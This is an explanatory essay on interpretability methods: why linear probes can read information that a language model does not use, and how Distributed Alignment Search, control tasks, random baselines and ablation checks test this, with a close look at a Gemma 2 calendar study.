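A probe can read a property from a vector almost perfectly even if the model ignores that property or uses it in another form. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, report what looks like an extreme case. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" and trained a linear probe to predict the day of the year, as a point on a circle, from the residual stream. At the layer they chose, the probe explained 98% of the variance.

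They then removed different parts of the vector at that layer. The intact model answered 42% of the questions correctly.

| Part removed | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The probe's subspace | 0.6 |
| Four random directions (average) | 0.04 |
| Four-dimensional subspace from Distributed Alignment Search | 42 |

After the last removal, the model gave no correct answers. Removing subspaces found in the same way reduced accuracy to zero in two Qwen 2.5 models and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe reads the date from directions the model doesn't use in its computation.

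### Distributed Alignment Search

Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds a subspace by intervening on the model. The original version, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), swaps values between inputs. Suppose one prompt asks which month is two months after May, and another asks the same about August. The researcher replaces the part of the first prompt's vector in a candidate subspace with the same part of the second prompt's vector. If the subspace contains the starting month, the answer should change from July to October. An optimizer adjusts the subspace to make such swaps succeed as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed.

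Feucht and colleagues used this version in their study of months. The usual score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes measuring this share on new examples. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) points out that the researcher still has to find the right number of dimensions by trial and error.

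Fadnavis and colleagues changed the objective and searched for the directions whose removal made the correct answer least likely. (The main text describes the opposite objective, but the paper's list of symbols and the results match this one.) A successful swap is evidence that a subspace contains a particular variable, but finding the subspace whose removal does the most damage shows only that the model can't work normally without it, not why.

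Even the swapping version needs controls, because a flexible search can succeed by accident. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests a single direction that affects which tense a model uses with a year. Its controls include a random subspace, a model with random weights, and swaps that use values from unrelated words instead of years. In most layers, these swaps never had the intended effect, and the highest success rate was 46%, which is worse than guessing.

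### The angle between the two subspaces

Fadnavis and colleagues also measured the angle between the probe's subspace and the DAS subspace. When both subspaces are lines, this is the ordinary angle between them. For larger subspaces, they found the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. They then averaged the angles between the paired directions.

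The result was about 88 degrees, which is what chance would produce. Two random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space have an average angle of about

arccos(√(*k*/*d*)).

With *k* = 2 and Gemma's *d* = 2,304, this is 88.3 degrees. The probe's directions are therefore no closer to the DAS subspace than random directions are.

However, two directions at right angles can carry the same information. Suppose the layers write the sense of "bank" into the residual stream twice, so that the loan vector is (4, 3, 3) and the river vector is (4, −3, −3). The directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles, yet either one separates the senses perfectly. If the model uses one and the probe uses the other, the probe still identifies the sense the model is using.

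Even directions that clearly affect the answers were far from the DAS subspace. Fadnavis and colleagues calculated how small changes in the vector would affect the model's error and took the four main directions. These were 85 degrees from the DAS subspace, but removing them lowered performance by 6 percentage points.

### Why high dimension makes probes easy to satisfy

There are eight ways to label three points in a plane using two labels. Unless the points lie on a single line, a straight line can separate the two labels in all eight cases. With four points, a straight line cannot separate the labels in two of the 16 cases. In a square, for example, no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other.

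In *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points if the points are in general position, meaning they have no special alignment. A probe has *d* weights and a threshold, so it has *d* + 1 adjustable numbers. Each labelled sentence adds one equation, such as "the score must be 1", and *d* + 1 independent linear equations in *d* + 1 unknowns always have a solution.

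A linear probe on GPT-2's 768-dimensional vectors can fit any labelling of up to 769 sentences, which is why it fits 200 randomly labelled sentences so easily. With 1,538 sentences, it can still fit half of all possible labellings. The main exception is sentences with identical vectors, such as those that start with "May" in a left-to-right model, because a probe can't give them different labels.

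The same problem may affect two smaller experiments in which Fadnavis and colleagues report perfect probes for addition and for positions on a number line. The experiments used 25 and 60 prompts in a space of 2,304 dimensions. If the researchers tested the probes on the same prompts they trained them on, near-perfect scores were almost guaranteed.

A probe should at least succeed on held-out sentences. With 40 held-out sentences, a probe trained on random labels will get about half right on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Someone who tests 12 layers and reports the best one could expect about 63% from random labels alone if the layers' results were independent. The figure would be somewhat lower in practice because layers resemble each other.

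### Random labels

Held-out accuracy shows that a probe has found a pattern that extends to new sentences, but the probe may have learned the pattern from its labels rather than from anything the model worked out. The control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, in which each word has the same arbitrary tag in every sentence, measure how much a probe can learn by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

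| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same network with only 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The neural network's extra flexibility hardly improved the score on the real task but made memorizing much easier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that when selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe relied on, though it didn't necessarily memorize the answers.

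The control can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A word-sense probe could have the same problem in a transformer's early layers, where vectors mostly reflect the word form.

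This control needs changes to work for word senses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it gives each word only one label, so "love" is always a noun or always a verb. Every use of "bank" would also get the same label, so a probe would have nothing to learn. A researcher could instead assign random labels to the clue words. Sentences with "loan" or "muddy" before "bank" might get label A, and those with "cashier" or "fishing" might get label B. If the probe learns these groups as easily as the real senses, it may be memorizing clues in both cases.

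A network with random weights is another useful baseline. Fadnavis and colleagues found that their date probe explained 95.6% of the variance in Pythia 1.4B before training and 99.8% after. An untrained network still gives "March" and "15" their own vectors, so a probe can learn from its labels where each belongs in the calendar. Random attention also mixes some of the vector for "loan" into the vector at "bank", so a probe might separate the senses of "bank" in a model that has learned nothing.

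### New contexts, matched grammar and neighboring words

Holding out clue words is a stricter test than holding out sentences. If "loan" and "muddy" appear only in the training sentences and "cashier" and "fishing" only in the test sentences, the probe can't succeed by memorizing individual clues, but it can still succeed by detecting that the text is about money.

Testing a probe on other words, such as "cashier", helps separate a word's sense from the subject of the text. When a word's senses are related, success on new words can be more interesting than failure. If a probe trained on the animal and food senses of "lamb" and "chicken" also worked for "salmon", it would have found a general difference between animals and food.

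Matching the examples of each sense for grammar and capitalization prevents a probe from using those cues to tell the senses apart. A probe can separate "May" from "may" by the capital letter alone, and the noun "can" from the verb by part of speech. Both senses of "bank" are nouns, but one might appear more often as a subject or after a particular preposition.

A probe on a neutral neighboring word tests whether the information is specific to the ambiguous word. In "She signed a loan and drove to the bank", a researcher can train a second probe on the vector at "the". If this probe predicts the sense of "bank" about as well as the one at "bank" itself, both are probably detecting the topic of the sentence. In a left-to-right model, the neighbor should come before the ambiguous word, because the vectors at later words may contain that word's sense. In a masked model, the vectors on both sides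 may contain it.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict which vectors from a model's written-out reasoning will work when copied into another run. Vectors from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main comparison beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

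The result at "bank" could be genuine even if a probe also scores well at the neighboring word. The model may represent the financial sense as the word form plus the topic of money, which could be readable throughout the sentence. The control measures how widely the information is spread, but finding out whether the model uses it at "bank" requires an intervention.

### Removing or adding a direction

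*Lagged Coupling* (2026) calls a readable quantity causal only if an edit along the probe's direction changes the model's answer more than matched control edits do. The paper reports that representations become readable before they become causal during training, so a probe may succeed on a partly trained model that doesn't yet use what the probe reads.

For "bank", a researcher could remove the probe's direction and check whether "account" becomes less likely in financial sentences while predictions in river sentences stay the same. The researcher could also steer the model by adding the direction to the vector at "bank" in "He walked to the bank" and checking whether words about money become more likely. As a control, the researcher would add a random direction of the same length.

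A probe may rely partly on information the model uses and partly on information it does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) used sparse autoencoder features to study a truthfulness probe for Gemma 2 9B. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's output. Removing features in both groups changed up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features.

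In other studies, the readable subspace clearly affected the model's answers. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, used a form of regression to find subspaces for numerical properties such as birth years. Editing these subspaces changed the answers to questions like "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" Engels and colleagues changed models' answers by moving a month around the circle that their probe had found. These results show that readable and used directions don't always differ, though Fadnavis and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch is a general problem for probes.

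### Why removing a direction can mislead

Removing a direction doesn't necessarily remove the information. In the example where the stream contains the sense of "bank" twice, suppose a probe uses only the second number. Removing that direction leaves (4, 0, 3) and (4, 0, −3). The original probe fails, but a new one can read the sense from the third number. If later layers use the third number, the predictions don't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the sense. If they use the second number, the predictions get worse even though the sense is still in the vector.

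In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found both patterns in small models trained on artificial tasks. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe at the same layer, and it matched the original probe's accuracy in every case tested. Removing the direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third on a task that required tracking how deeply brackets were nested. On two other tasks, including tracking whether a string had an odd or even number of 1s, it reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%.

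Jiang then kept removing directions and training new probes until no probe beat chance or the number of removed directions reached a limit. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task in the second group, this eliminated 78% to 98% of the models' above-chance accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. The models had therefore depended on the information, even though removing one direction had little effect.

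The same redundancy exists in large language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes removing a ten-dimensional subspace that identified a text's language. The original probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three of four models, but a retrained probe stayed above 99.7%. However, retraining in high dimensions can inflate a probe's score, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) says may have happened with a new probe fitted to 420 examples in 3,584 dimensions.

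Removing a direction also affects any unrelated information that overlaps with it. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional stream destroyed between 31% and 64% of the models' above-chance accuracy. A large drop in accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the drop from removing random subspaces of the same size, which should ideally also contain a similar share of the variation in the vectors.

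### The calendar result reconsidered

These problems weaken both parts of the calendar result. The probe's subspace accounted for only about 3.1% of the vector's length, compared with 4.1% for a random four-dimensional subspace. Jiang treats the effect of removing a direction as uninterpretable unless that direction captures at least three times as much of the vectors' variation as a random one. The probe's subspace seems to fall far short of that, so removing it could have had little effect because there was little to remove.

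Fadnavis and colleagues don't report retraining the probe after the removal. They did try LEACE, a method designed to erase everything a linear probe can read, and accuracy rose by one point. This is better evidence that the model didn't need readable date information at that place in the network. But they write that the removal affected the "pre-token position", presumably the last position before the answer. If so, later layers could still use attention to get the dates from the earlier positions where they appear.

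The collapse after removing the DAS subspace is also hard to interpret, because it looks like more than a loss of information about dates. Fadnavis and colleagues measured the model's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct answer. A model that had lost the dates completely could still guess evenly among 365 possible durations, for an error of ln 365 ≈ 5.9. Removing the DAS subspace raised the error by 69, making the correct answer about 10³⁰ times less likely, and none of the model's answers then began with a number.

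The DAS subspace accounted for 19% of the vector's length, almost five times as much as a random one. Removing the four directions with the most variance, which weren't chosen for the damage this would do, already caused a drop of 18.5 percentage points. The autoencoder features closest to the DAS subspace also respond to the word "is", which ends the prompts that the paper analyzes token by token. A part of the vector that is the same for every question can't distinguish one pair of dates from another.

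The damage wasn't completely general, since the model still answered every simple addition and counting question correctly. The subspace's directions also resembled the embeddings of month names and numbers, so the subspace may well contain information about dates. The original form of DAS would be a better test. A researcher would replace the subspace's content for one pair of dates with its content for another pair, then check whether the model gives the duration between the second pair. In one experiment, Fadnavis and colleagues shifted the content toward a different date, but they measured the shift within the subspace rather than in the model's answers.

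Jiang found one clearer case of readable information that a model didn't need. The model was Mamba, a sequence model that isn't a transformer, and the result comes from a single training run on the odd-or-even task. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe did hardly better than guessing, yet the model still solved the task. The information could still have survived in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't read.

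### What a probe can still show

A probe that passes the controls has found a real property of the vector, whether or not the model uses it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a precise standard for such claims: a vector encodes an answer only if a linear readout recovers it, recovers the opposite answer from a minimally different prompt, and outperforms two control readouts. By this standard, the models it studied could encode the direction of cause and effect but fail to express it in their yes-or-no answers, so a test of the answers alone would have missed it.

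The layers can only draw on information in the text, but they can make it much easier to extract, and a simple probe measures how easy it is. If a linear probe separates new uses of "bank" by sense in a trained model but not in an untrained one, training has made the senses more accessible. This is good evidence that the vectors differ by sense, even without an intervention.

A probe can be useful even when it finds information the model does not use. Someone who wants to sort documents by the sense of "bank" only needs a probe that works on new documents. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks, so a more elaborate tool may not help. But a probe meant to warn when the model has misunderstood "bank" needs to read information that later layers use. If it reads a copy of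 the sense that those layers ignore, it could indicate a river while the model writes about loans.
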